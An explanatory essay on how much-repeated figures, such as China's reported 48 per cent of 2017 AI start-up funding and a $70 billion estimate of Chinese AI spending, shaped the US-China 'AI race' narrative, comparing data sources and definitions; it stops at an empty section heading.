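# How headline statistics built and sustained the story of an AI arms race

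## What is the AI race narrative, and which figures were said to prove it?

The AI race narrative is the claim that countries, chiefly the United States and China, are competing for leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) and that one of them will win. Its military form is called the "AI arms race". Politicians, executives and commentators have repeated the claim since about 2017, often citing a number as proof, such as China's share of the world's start-up funding or its count of scientific papers. Such a number becomes a headline statistic when people keep repeating it without its publisher's definitions and caveats.

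The narrative is still in daily use. In July 2025 the Trump administration released an AI action plan that it presented as a way to win the race, and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line. The legal and security publication Lawfare has collected similar language from Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Hegseth and Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening American developers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the technology industry helped spread the idea. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by diplomats, academics and former officials who dispute the whole framing.

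### From a board game to a national plan

The phrase "AI arms race" is older than the story about China. In a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, a group of AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, a global AI arms race would be almost inevitable.

The story about China usually starts with a match of the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Few Americans noticed, but the Asia Society says more than 280 million people in China watched. It has published a comparison of the match with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center dates China's surge in AI from the same match and asserts that China has in many cases already overtaken the United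 States.

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Four specialists on Chinese technology policy soon published an English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan has three stages, ending in 2020, 2025 and 2030, each with a general aim and a monetary target for the size of the AI industry.

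That autumn Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that he had read the plan and that it was "pretty simple". His next words became perhaps the best-known forecast in the debate. The table compares them, as recorded in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), with the stages of the plan he was summarising.

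| Stage | Aim in the plan | Target for the core AI industry | Target including related industries | Schmidt's summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with advanced world levels | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB | "they will be better than us" |
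| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

The middle row fits worst. Reaching a leading level in "some technologies" is a much weaker claim than being better than the United States. More important, these were a government's targets, and Schmidt immediately said so. When someone later asked him how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years, he was more measured. He assumed that the American lead would last those five years, with China catching up extremely quickly and "possibly" drawing level at the end. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

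The milder answer did not spread. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented the target as Schmidt's own prediction. A year later, in *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, a review essay in Foreign Affairs (November 2018), Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding quoted the three dates as something Schmidt had "warned", even though they were arguing against exaggerating China's strength. Schmidt is partly to blame, because he called the occasion a Sputnik moment and wanted it to lead to a national strategy.

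The State Council also cited statistics, noting in the plan that China already ranked second in the world in scientific papers and invention patents. A paragraph later, it conceded that China still lagged developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The State Council therefore did not treat these high counts as proof that China had caught up.

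### Which contest?

"Race" covers at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

In an economic contest, countries compete to earn the most from AI or to put it to the widest use. Much depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, as distinct from its invention. Countries that adopt a technology late can fall far behind. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. But such a contest need not have a loser. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers predicted in the 2010s that AI could add nearly $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 70 per cent of it going to the United States and China together.

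A research contest is about who makes the discoveries and employs the people who make them. A country can lead in research and trail in the economic contest, and the best-known book of the period, *AI Superpowers* (2018), relied on that possibility. Its author, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, granted that America was stronger in fundamental research. He thought this mattered less and less because the big discovery, deep learning (training many-layered networks on large amounts of data), had already been made. In his view, the remaining work was to apply it, and China had the entrepreneurs and the data to do so. Zwetsloot and colleagues answered that deep learning had advanced through a long series of small and medium-sized innovations, which were still coming. Both sides accepted that America led in research and that China had more data, but they disagreed about which contest mattered.

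An arms race in the strict sense is a competing military build-up. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who had interviewed Schmidt on stage in 2017, examined whether AI fits that meaning. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

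Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about comparable powers and entangled policies, but military AI did not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in an American defence budget of over $700 billion for fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent. Even if the Pentagon had doubled that sum in a year, its total budget would have grown by less than one extra percentage point, far below Wallace's threshold. The argument is weak in one respect, because the definition concerns two states and the $5 billion covers only American spending. Scharre has since kept his view. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the defence budget and spoke of an "adoption competition".

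In 2021 he preferred the term "security dilemma", which describes a situation where the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. He still thought the danger was real. Militaries that believe they are in a race may field AI systems before testing them properly, even if they are wrong about the race.

Some analysts kept the older phrase, "arms race." CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) forecast many AI arms races, among many countries and some armed groups, rather than a single one between the United States and China. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), is closer to Scharre's view, arguing that AI is software and that developing it is largely a business competition.

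### The figures and what they measure

The early statistics were mostly about money and people. The most famous was the estimate that Chinese companies took 48 per cent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017. Others were estimates of Chinese state spending and counts of papers, patents and researchers. Later, attention moved to the gap between the best American and Chinese models on standard tests, and to the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train and run those models.

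Funding, budgets, researchers and compute are input indicators, which measure what goes into AI development, while papers, patents and models are output indicators, which measure what comes out. Inputs are evidence of effort, but a country can have a lot of them and waste them. Outputs are closer to results, but a patent count gives an unused patent the same weight as one that starts an industry.

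Much of the public case for an AI arms race rested on inputs such as data, research funding and graduates. At a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, the candidate Andrew Yang said America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", citing China's data and its investment in research (Pascal and Hwang 2019). The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* cites graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics: 1.3 million a year in China against 300,000 in the United States. That ratio of a little over four to one is about the same as the ratio of the two populations, and most of those graduates never work on AI. China also has more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, but people inside Tencent, the company behind WeChat, described its struggle to combine data held by its own departments. Data on Chinese shoppers is also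 of limited use for military problems.

Stanford University's AI Index and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publish many of the figures that people now cite, and have also done much of the checking. The AI Index is an annual statistical report on AI that began in 2017. CSET opened in 2019 and studies technology and security with an in-house data science team. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the Foreign Affairs essay, now runs CSET, as ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* reports.

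### Counting something with no edges

Another of the three, Jeffrey Ding, identified a difficulty that affects all of these statistics. In June 2019 he testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and called it the "AI abstraction problem". The term AI covers so much, from branches of mathematics to swarms of drones, that an analyst can count it in almost any way and get almost any answer. Someone has to decide whether a company that sells delivery-scheduling software is an AI company, or whether a paper on image compression is an AI paper, and the total depends on those decisions.

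The Chinese plan, for example, sets a 2025 target of 400 billion RMB for the "core" AI industry and 5 trillion RMB when "related" industries are included, more than twelve times as much. An official or a journalist can quote either figure as the size of China's AI industry. Research counts also depend on definitions. CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* compares the shares of China, the United States and the European Union in the most-cited 1 per cent of articles, first for AI as a whole and then for computer vision, robotics and language processing separately. Who leads, and the year the lead changes, depends on the field chosen and on how the analysts decided which articles were about AI.

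A published figure can rise even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose a data company first reports that AI start-ups in an imaginary country raised $10 billion in 2020. A year later, it revises that figure to $11 billion under the same definition because it has found some deals it had missed. It also redefines AI companies to include makers of driverless cars, which raises the 2020 figure to $15 billion. Under the wider definition, start-ups raised $16.4 billion in 2021, so the real increase from 2020 was $1.4 billion.

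Investors put about 9 per cent more into AI, but a journalist who compares the old report with the new one sees funding rise from $10 billion to $16.4 billion and reports a 64 per cent jump. Shares are even more misleading, because a country's share can fall when its own figure is unchanged and another country's rises.

### A statistic about the story itself

One headline statistic measured the spread of the narrative itself. In their 2018 essay, Zwetsloot and colleagues reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned more than 50,000 results, up from fewer than 300 before 2016. They did not explain how they made the comparison.

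Google's result counts are a poor way to measure this. On New Year's Day 2015, the computer scientist Ernest Davis searched for an exact phrase, and Google reported about 2,840,000 results but showed him only 40. When he repeated the search eighteen days later, Google reported about 119,000 results, a factor of 24 fewer, and showed him 28 (Davis, *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*, 2015). Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, called the counts "really broad estimates" and said they were not necessarily a measure of interest in a term, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024).

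A rise from 300 to 50,000 is large enough that the direction is probably right, but its true size is unknown. A smaller figure in the same essay deserved more attention. The news database LexisNexis was gaining about one article a week on the subject.

CSET's *Mainframes* later searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew, largely because journalists were writing more about AI overall. Their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol and two years before the Chinese plan. The sample was narrow, with only three outlets, two of them for specialist readers. A follow-up study by CSET found a different pattern elsewhere, with coverage in the foreign-policy press growing more varied while outlets for general readers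 converged on competition.

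## Did China really attract half of the world's AI start-up funding?

China came close in 2017, by one firm's count. In February 2018 CB Insights, an American company that sells data on start-ups, reported that AI start-ups worldwide had raised $15.2 billion the previous year, with 48 per cent going to Chinese companies and 38 per cent to American ones. Chinese AI start-ups had never out-raised American ones before. *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms* (Ouyang, 2018), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put China's share for 2016 at only 11.3 per cent. The CB Insights report came out seven months after the State Council's plan, so readers could easily take China's gain as the plan's first result.

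CB Insights counted equity funding, the money that investors pay for shares in a company. Start-ups get only a small part of what the world spends on AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, cites an estimate that $26 billion to $39 billion went into AI in 2016. About 70 per cent of that was companies' internal spending, and some 20 per cent was investment in start-ups. If 2017 was similar, China's 48 per cent of start-up funding was about a tenth of all AI investment.

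### What the headlines left out

Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the money in only 9 per cent of the deals. The average Chinese deal was therefore about nine times as large as the average deal elsewhere, and the national total depended on a few very big rounds. The Verge, in an article reprinted by Machine Learning Times, reported the two figures together and warned that this was not "a straightforward victory for China".

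Other outlets were less careful. Peng rounded 48 per cent up to half in the headline of *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* and never gave China's share of deals. He also put the world total at "over" $12.5 billion, although other reporters cited CB Insights' figure of $15.2 billion. MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year* introduced the funding shares with "So long, America". It correctly added that the American share of deals had fallen from 77 per cent in 2013 to 50 per cent in 2017, but 50 per cent was still more than five times China's share.

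Brachmann (2018) gave the oddest version of the claim in *China Outpaces U.S. in AI Startup Funding, Aims for AI Dominance*, an article on the patent-news site IPWatchdog, writing that America was giving up its lead in "early stage" funding. Early-stage rounds are small, and China's total came largely from very large later rounds, such as the $460 million that the facial-recognition company Face++ raised in its third main round.

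### Four counts of the same year

ABI Research, a technology market research firm, also found that China led in AI start-up funding in 2017, but by a smaller margin. According to its *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments*, Chinese start-ups raised $4.9 billion from 19 investments and American ones raised $4.4 billion from 155.

A summer 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing gave a far bigger figure. According to Axios's summary, two-thirds of global AI investment "today" was going to China. *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding*, in China Banking News, gives the underlying numbers, which cover only 2017: $27.7 billion out of $39.5 billion, or about 70 per cent.

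| Who counted | What they counted | World total | Chinese companies | China's share | Chinese deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Private equity investment in start-ups, with estimates for undisclosed deals | $16 billion | about $5.8 billion | 36% | about 60 |
| ABI Research | Venture capital | $10.7 billion | $4.9 billion | 46% | 19 |
| CB Insights | Equity funding of start-ups | $15.2 billion | about $7.3 billion | 48% | 9% of all deals |
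| Tsinghua University | Funding of AI companies | $39.5 billion | $27.7 billion | 70% | 369 |

The estimates differ mostly in their figures for China. Their totals for the rest of the world range from about $6 billion to $12 billion, a factor of two, while those for China differ by a factor of almost six.

China's share of the world's deals is just as uncertain. It was 31 per cent in Tsinghua's data and 9 per cent in CB Insights'. The 9 per cent helps put the 48 per cent share of funding in perspective, but it may be too low if Western databases miss small Chinese rounds. The OECD's sample does appear to include few small Chinese deals, since the average AI deal in 2017 was $147 million in China and $14 million in America. The OECD found a similar gap across all industries, with an average of $200 million per round for Chinese start-ups and $22 million for American ones.

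### Where the differences come from

Some of the gap exists because the counts covered different kinds of funding. Venture capital is a narrower category than equity funding, and the two counts limited to it gave the lowest world totals. ABI counted $10.7 billion, and Xie's *Venture capital investment in AI doubled to US$12 billion in 2017* reports that the accounting firm KPMG found $12 billion.

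Mergers and acquisitions matter more for the comparison between countries. Many American start-ups eventually sell themselves to a company like Google or Apple, and venture capital totals leave out the sale price. CSET included mergers in its 2020 study of private AI investment and found that they significantly reduced China's share. Outside China, mergers may have been worth more than venture capital from 2015 to 2019.

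Some deals have no published value. The OECD estimated these using the average of deals under $10 million in the same country and period, assuming that large amounts usually become public. This added about 6 per cent to the total for 2011 to mid-2018. According to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024), CSET used median values from similar transactions and concluded that the true market could be twice what public data showed. Mergers probably explain the difference, because buyers often don't disclose the price.

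Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, written by CSET's Zachary Arnold, reports that disclosed investment in 2019 was $25.2 billion for American companies and $5.4 billion for Chinese ones. Adding estimates of undisclosed investment raises the totals to $47.5 billion and $7.2 billion, which increases the American total from less than five times the Chinese total to more than six times.

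The hardest decision in counting AI start-up funding is which companies to include. In 2017, China's total depended largely on whether ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the news app Toutiao and the video app Douyin, was counted. It raised $3 billion that year, the largest investment in the OECD's data and about half of everything the OECD counted for China. ByteDance used machine learning to choose what each user saw, as Facebook did. Whether to class it as an AI start-up or as a media company with good software is a matter of judgment.

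CB Insights classed ByteDance, the owner of Toutiao, as an AI start-up. In January 2018, Fortune (2018) printed the firm's list of the 100 most promising AI start-ups, and ByteDance had the most funding, at $3.1 billion. Seventy-six of the 100 were American. China Money Network (2018), a news and data service covering Chinese venture capital, left Toutiao, Alibaba and Tencent out of its own ranking because it considered them general technology companies that merely use AI. In the same document, it repeated Tsinghua's 70 per cent figure without asking which companies the figure included.

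China Money Network did notice how loosely "AI company" was defined. Within about a month in 2018, Tsinghua counted 1,011 Chinese AI companies and a Beijing city commission counted 4,040. It also warned that Chinese companies had a record of exaggerating their fundraising, which would inflate any funding total based on their announcements.

Tsinghua must have used a broad definition. It credited companies in Beijing alone with more than 250 billion yuan (very roughly $38 billion) in funding between 2015 and early 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI industry gets the most funding*. The OECD's estimate for the whole world, over a period more than twice as long, was a little above $50 billion.

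### Reclassifying a single deal

China's lead in ABI's figures was so small that the ranking could easily have changed. China attracted $4.9 billion of the $10.7 billion total, or 46 per cent, and America attracted $4.4 billion, or 41 per cent.

Suppose that one of the 19 Chinese deals was worth $1 billion, and that an analyst decides the company is a media business rather than an AI business. Removing the deal from both China's total and the world's leaves China with $3.9 billion out of $9.7 billion, or 40 per cent. America's total is still $4.4 billion, but its share is now 45 per cent, so reclassifying one company has put America ahead of China without any change in what investors spent.

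China's total exceeded America's by $0.5 billion, so excluding any Chinese deal larger than that would put America ahead. ABI named ByteDance as the best-funded Chinese start-up in its data, with over $3 billion. If all of that was counted in the 2017 total, excluding the company would cut China's share to about 25 per cent and raise America's to 57.

China's lead over America was larger in CB Insights' ranking, at about $1.5 billion, but removing ByteDance would erase that lead too. Assuming that the firm counted the $3 billion, as its list of start-ups suggests, China's share of funding would fall to about 35 per cent and America's would rise to 47. The American total also includes large deals that an analyst could dispute, but a decision about any one of them was much less likely to matter, because ABI's data has 155 American deals averaging $28 million, against a Chinese average of $258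 million.

### The reversal

China lost first place in 2018. ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check*, published on 30 October 2019, reported that American start-ups raised $9.7 billion that year, or 52.3 per cent of the world's AI venture capital. ABI found that Chinese funding grew by 54 per cent, to $7.4 billion, although the title suggests a slump. American funding grew by 120 per cent, so China's share fell to about 40 per cent.

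The South China Morning Post's *China's AI start-ups are closing more funding deals* gives later figures from CB Insights, which show a much sharper turn. China's share fell from 48 per cent in 2017 to 21 per cent in 2018 and 11 per cent in 2019, while America's rose to 60 and then 64 per cent. Funding for Chinese start-ups fell from about $7.3 billion to $4.7 billion and then $2.9 billion.

ABI reported that Chinese funding rose by half in 2018, while CB Insights reported that it fell by more than a third. Robert's *Chinese think tank highlights the country's AI strength* gives a third estimate for that year, from the Wuzhen Institute, of $15.7 billion, or nearly 47 per cent of the world total. Respectable-looking sources therefore put China's share for 2018 at 21, 40 or 47 per cent.

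The picture is clearer by 2019, when CSET found that American companies took 64 per cent of disclosed investment. CB Insights' data show the same share, although CSET used a wider definition and its world total was 50 per cent larger. China had about 14 per cent in CSET's count and 11 per cent in CB Insights'. In *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies* (2021), the OECD, now using the commercial database Preqin, described a spike in Chinese investment in 2017 and 2018 and a slump in 2019.

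In CSET's longer series, investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell back by 2019. CSET called the 2019 level near that of 2015, which is a bit loose, since it was 71 per cent higher. The series implies investment of around $3 billion in 2015, $16 billion in 2017 and $5.4 billion in 2019. The 2017 figure is more than three times ABI's for the same year.

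China's share of deals, unlike its share of funding, rose from 9 per cent in 2017 to 13 per cent in 2019 by CB Insights' count, so the number of Chinese companies finding investors held up better than the amount invested. Funding was still concentrated in a few large rounds. The South China Morning Post mentions $750 million for Megvii, the owner of Face++, and $600 million for the chip designer Horizon Robotics, which together come to almost half of China's total for the year.

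### How much of it was real?

The boom was real, as four organisations using several databases and different definitions all found a steep rise. In CB Insights' data, funding for Chinese start-ups rose from roughly $0.7 billion in 2016 to $7.3 billion in 2017. Without $3 billion for ByteDance, the 2017 total is $4.3 billion, still six times the 2016 figure. Even the OECD, whose figure for China's share in 2017 was the lowest, found that it had risen from 3 per cent in 2015 to 36 per cent.

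The fall by 2019 was also real, partly because Chinese venture capital was cooling generally. Chris Lai, a partner at the Beijing investment firm Shunwei Capital, told the South China Morning Post that investors had "sensed a bubble" from the second half of 2018, because most AI projects had not performed well. But a good part of the drop in China's *share* came from growth elsewhere. If Chinese start-ups had raised $7.3 billion again in 2019, and everyone else had raised what they did, China's share would still have halved, to about 24 per cent by CB Insights' count.

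Whether China ever overtook America depends on the definitions used, as does whether its share peaked at a third, a half or two-thirds of the world total. China led for a year in the counts by CB Insights and ABI, but probably only because both treated ByteDance as an AI company. The defensible finding from 2017, though not the one people remembered, is that Chinese AI start-ups had gone from almost nothing to a major share of the market in two years, which was remarkable enough.

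In a retrospective for Brookings, Arnold thought that the boom of 2015 to 2017 had prompted many of the media claims that China was outspending America. He began his advice to American policymakers with "Don't panic about China" and warned that misjudging China's position could lead to rushed or overbroad policies.

### Still 48 per cent

People kept citing the peak figure after funding had fallen. Kai-Fu Lee had used the 48 per cent figure in *AI Superpowers* in 2018, and Jeffrey Ding cited it in June 2019, in the same testimony where he described the "AI abstraction problem". Ding was among the most careful analysts of Chinese AI, so carelessness alone can't explain why the number lasted. It was precise, it came from an American firm with no obvious reason to flatter China, and it had by then received far more publicity than the figures for 2018.

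There was less excuse for repeating the 2017 figures by December 2019, five weeks after ABI had put America back in first place. That month, The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) again gave the 48 and 38 per cent figures as background. The article reported that the Chinese government was probably spending less on AI than previously believed. Its sentence about start-ups was accurate because it specified 2017, but a reader would still have come away thinking that China was ahead in 2019, when its share of start-up funding was somewhere between 11 and 14 per cent.

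### Twenty-three to one

The gap is now much larger. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. America had 83 per cent of the world total and China less than 4 per cent. The data come from the firm Quid and cover venture capital and similar private financing for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Mergers and public share offerings are in a separate, larger total.

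Very large deals still dominate. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised that year. But the test that reversed the 2017 ranking barely changes this one, because America still leads by about 20 to 1 without OpenAI's round. America also had more newly funded companies, 1,953 to China's 161. In 2017, China led in funding but not in number of deals.

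A second count also puts American firms far ahead, though by a smaller margin. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports $194 billion for American firms and $13.9 billion for Chinese ones, a ratio of 14 to 1. Even if the world's five largest deals, worth nearly $63 billion together, were all subtracted from the American total, the ratio would still be above 9 to 1.

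The totals are still as uncertain as they were in 2017. For 2025, the AI Index reports $344.7 billion worldwide, the OECD $258.7 billion, and Hauerhof and Sandberg (2026), at the financial data company S&P Global, $235 billion. Estimates for past years also change. The OECD's 2021 study put the world's AI venture capital for 2012 at less than $3 billion, while its newer study, which also uses Preqin's data, puts it at about $8.3 billion. Preqin adds old deals as it finds them, and the OECD's sample grew from 8,300 firms to more than 33,000, so the increase is some mixture of revision and redefinition.

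None of these series measures everything a country spends on AI. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which presents CSET's current data, the series excludes companies' own research and capital spending, government funding and all publicly traded companies. It therefore omits the internal budgets of companies such as Google in the United States and Alibaba in China.

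Leaving out government money affects China's figure most. Stanford HAI cautions that private figures probably understate Chinese spending, because state-backed guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That sum covers 24 years, so it can't be compared with a single year's $12.4 billion. A fairer comparison uses the AI Index's running totals since 2013, which are $757 billion for America and $132 billion for China. Adding the whole $184 billion to the Chinese total would cut the American lead from almost six times to about 2.4 times. This is still a rough comparison, because the periods don't match and money from guidance funds that joined private rounds may be counted twice.

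## Was the Chinese government spending tens of billions a year on AI research?

The Chinese government almost certainly did not spend tens of billions of dollars on AI research in 2018, the year that analysts have examined most closely. Counts of start-up funding leave out government research budgets, and Americans who wanted a figure for China's government spending tended to use $70 billion.

At a breakfast event on 26 July 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, the lieutenant general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force, estimated that "total spending on artificial intelligence systems in China" was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020 (Pawlyk, 2018, *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*). That implies growth of about 80 per cent a year for three years. Jamieson did not explain how she had arrived at either figure.

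She cited them to put a third number in perspective. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she said that by 2030 China wanted a domestic AI industry "boasting" $150 billion "in cash". The State Council's 2017 plan does set a 2030 target of 1 trillion RMB, about $150 billion, for the core AI industry. But that target is for the size of the industry, not for cash that anyone would hold or spend. Majalla's *Can the Pentagon Win the AI Arms Race?* correctly described it as the size of the industry that China hoped to foster.

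Taken literally, the $70 billion covered all spending on AI systems in China, including banks buying software and cities buying cameras. Jamieson mentioned neither the government nor research. Even as a forecast of all AI spending, the figure was probably much too high. The market research firm IDC expected AI spending in China to reach $14.75 billion in 2023, according to CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023). That is about a fifth of what Jamieson had predicted for 2020, although IDC may have used a narrower definition.

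### Seventy billion against four

Jamieson told her audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending." Within days, The Next Web (2018) repeated her figures and made the comparison, putting American spending at a couple of billion dollars. A year later, an opinion piece in The Hill, *America is in an AI fight for its life*, contrasted the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research and development (R&D) in fiscal 2020.

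China's apparent lead of more than 17 to 1 comes from comparing a forecast for the whole country, companies included, with the research budget of a single American department. The American figure left out Google, Microsoft and the $25 billion or more that investors put into American AI companies in 2019. The $4 billion was also an estimate. Acquisition Talk's *CRS report on artificial intelligence, China, and acquisition* (2019) explains that the Pentagon's budget has no separate line for AI, so analysts have to pick the projects out of many programmes.

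By the end of 2019, people were describing the $70 billion as government spending. MIT Technology Review wrote that a number was circulating in Washington for what "the Chinese government is projected to spend on AI", and called its origin "something of a mystery". The article reported new research showing that the number was far too high, but it repeated the most important mistake, which was to treat the number as government spending.

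### An estimate from Chinese budgets

The new research came from CSET. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) began with the 2018 national accounts from China's Ministry of Finance, which include spending by local governments. These show 64.9 billion RMB for basic research and 371.8 billion for applied research and experimental development, or about $63 billion altogether. The accounts don't list AI spending separately, so Acharya and Arnold took one large funding programme to represent each kind of research, worked out AI's share of that programme, and applied the share to the national total.

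For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used data on the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. A keyword search of its 2018 grants found 1,268 that mentioned AI methods, which accounted for 3.1 per cent of the grant money. In the foundation's own statistics for its main grant programme, AI's share was 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. They settled on a range of 1 to 3 per cent.

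Applied research spending was harder to estimate. Acharya and Arnold looked at the National Key R&D Programs, which fund work on practical problems, and read 40 calls for proposals describing 594 sub-projects. They counted 22 sub-projects as AI under a strict standard, which required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method, and 85 under a generous one, which also accepted words such as "smart" and "robot". They assumed that sub-projects within a programme received equal amounts, and so estimated AI's share of the funding at 3 per cent under the strict standard and 13 per cent under the generous one. They then lowered the upper figure to 10 per cent because many of the "smart" projects would mostly pay for hardware.

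China does not publish a military research budget. However, the ministry's total for science and technology was 308.8 billion RMB larger than the sum of its itemised lines, and earlier scholars had suggested that such gaps hide defence spending. Acharya and Arnold assumed that the whole gap was military spending and that 60 per cent of it went to R&D, which gives at most 185 billion RMB. They then assumed that AI's share of this R&D was between 1 and 10 per cent, as in civilian research.

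| Kind of research | Government spending, 2018 | AI's share | Spending on AI | Stated certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 64.9 billion RMB | 1–3% | $90–290 million | low to moderate |
| Applied and experimental | 371.8 billion RMB | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | low |
| Military | up to 185 billion RMB | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | very low |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | very low |

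Acharya and Arnold asked readers to treat these numbers only as rough orders of magnitude. They had "low to moderate confidence" that China's government spent a few billion dollars, but "moderate to high confidence" that the much larger figures in circulation were wrong.

The estimate for applied research is the weakest step, and it supplies most of the total. The calls for proposals covered 13.6 billion RMB, less than 4 per cent of the spending they were supposed to represent, and the period they came from fell mostly in 2019, not 2018. The military figure is closer to a guess. Local governments accounted for most of the unexplained money, and they would be an odd channel for a defence budget.

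These problems matter less for the upper limit. If Acharya and Arnold had kept the generous 13 per cent, their maximum would have risen only to about $10 billion. Adding the largest possible military figure to the civilian one gives a public research budget of about $90 billion. Spending even $20 billion on AI would have taken more than a fifth of everything the Chinese state spent on research, including space, medicine, energy and weapons, and spending $70 billion would have taken more than three-quarters.

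The American government planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, including nearly $1 billion for civilian work. That total is within CSET's range for China. A month before the CSET study, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government panel led by Eric Schmidt, had said that China was investing more in AI than the United States, as the South China Morning Post noted in its report on the study.

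The estimate covers only 2018, and Chinese research budgets have grown since. The natural science foundation's budget was about 40 per cent larger in 2023, based on the figure in Luong (2024), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. If all the programmes grew by the same proportion, CSET's maximum would rise to about $12 billion, or more if AI's share also rose, which is quite likely.

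### A stricter definition of AI

Two months after CSET, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research corporation that works for the US federal government, published its own estimate. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) found $138 million in Chinese civilian government spending in 2018 that could fairly be compared with American federal spending.

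Most of the difference came from the definition of AI. The American government sorts its computing research into 11 categories, and a project belongs under AI only if none of the other ten fits it better. A robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics, and AI that protects a network counts as cybersecurity. Colvin and colleagues applied the same rule to China. They found 61 projects in a keyword search of the National Key R&D Programs, but kept only 11, worth $24 million, after reading the descriptions. Many of the others used the phrase "artificial intelligence" but had little or nothing to do with it.

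This cut AI's estimated share of the key programmes to 0.7 per cent, compared with CSET's 3 to 13 per cent, even though Colvin and colleagues had examined about 60 per cent more funding. For the natural science foundation, they found about 1 per cent, which matches CSET's lower figure. The remaining $82 million was their estimate for a new state "megaproject" devoted to AI. It had a budget of 870 million RMB for 16 research tasks, and they classed ten of those tasks as AI.

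The estimate depends heavily on the definition. With Colvin and colleagues' shares of 1 per cent of basic research and 0.7 per cent of applied research, CSET's method gives a civilian total of less than $500 million, compared with CSET's own range of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Colvin and colleagues would object to this calculation, because the programmes they examined make up only about a tenth of China's civilian research budget. They also chose those programmes because AI work was known to be there, so the shares may not hold elsewhere. They concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total from public data.

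Their $138 million is therefore a lower bound, and it too would make a poor headline statistic. The American government's budget request for the matching category was $654 million, but that figure covers the whole civilian government, while the Chinese one covers only parts of three programmes. The two figures therefore don't show that America was outspending China almost five to one.

### What guidance funds spend

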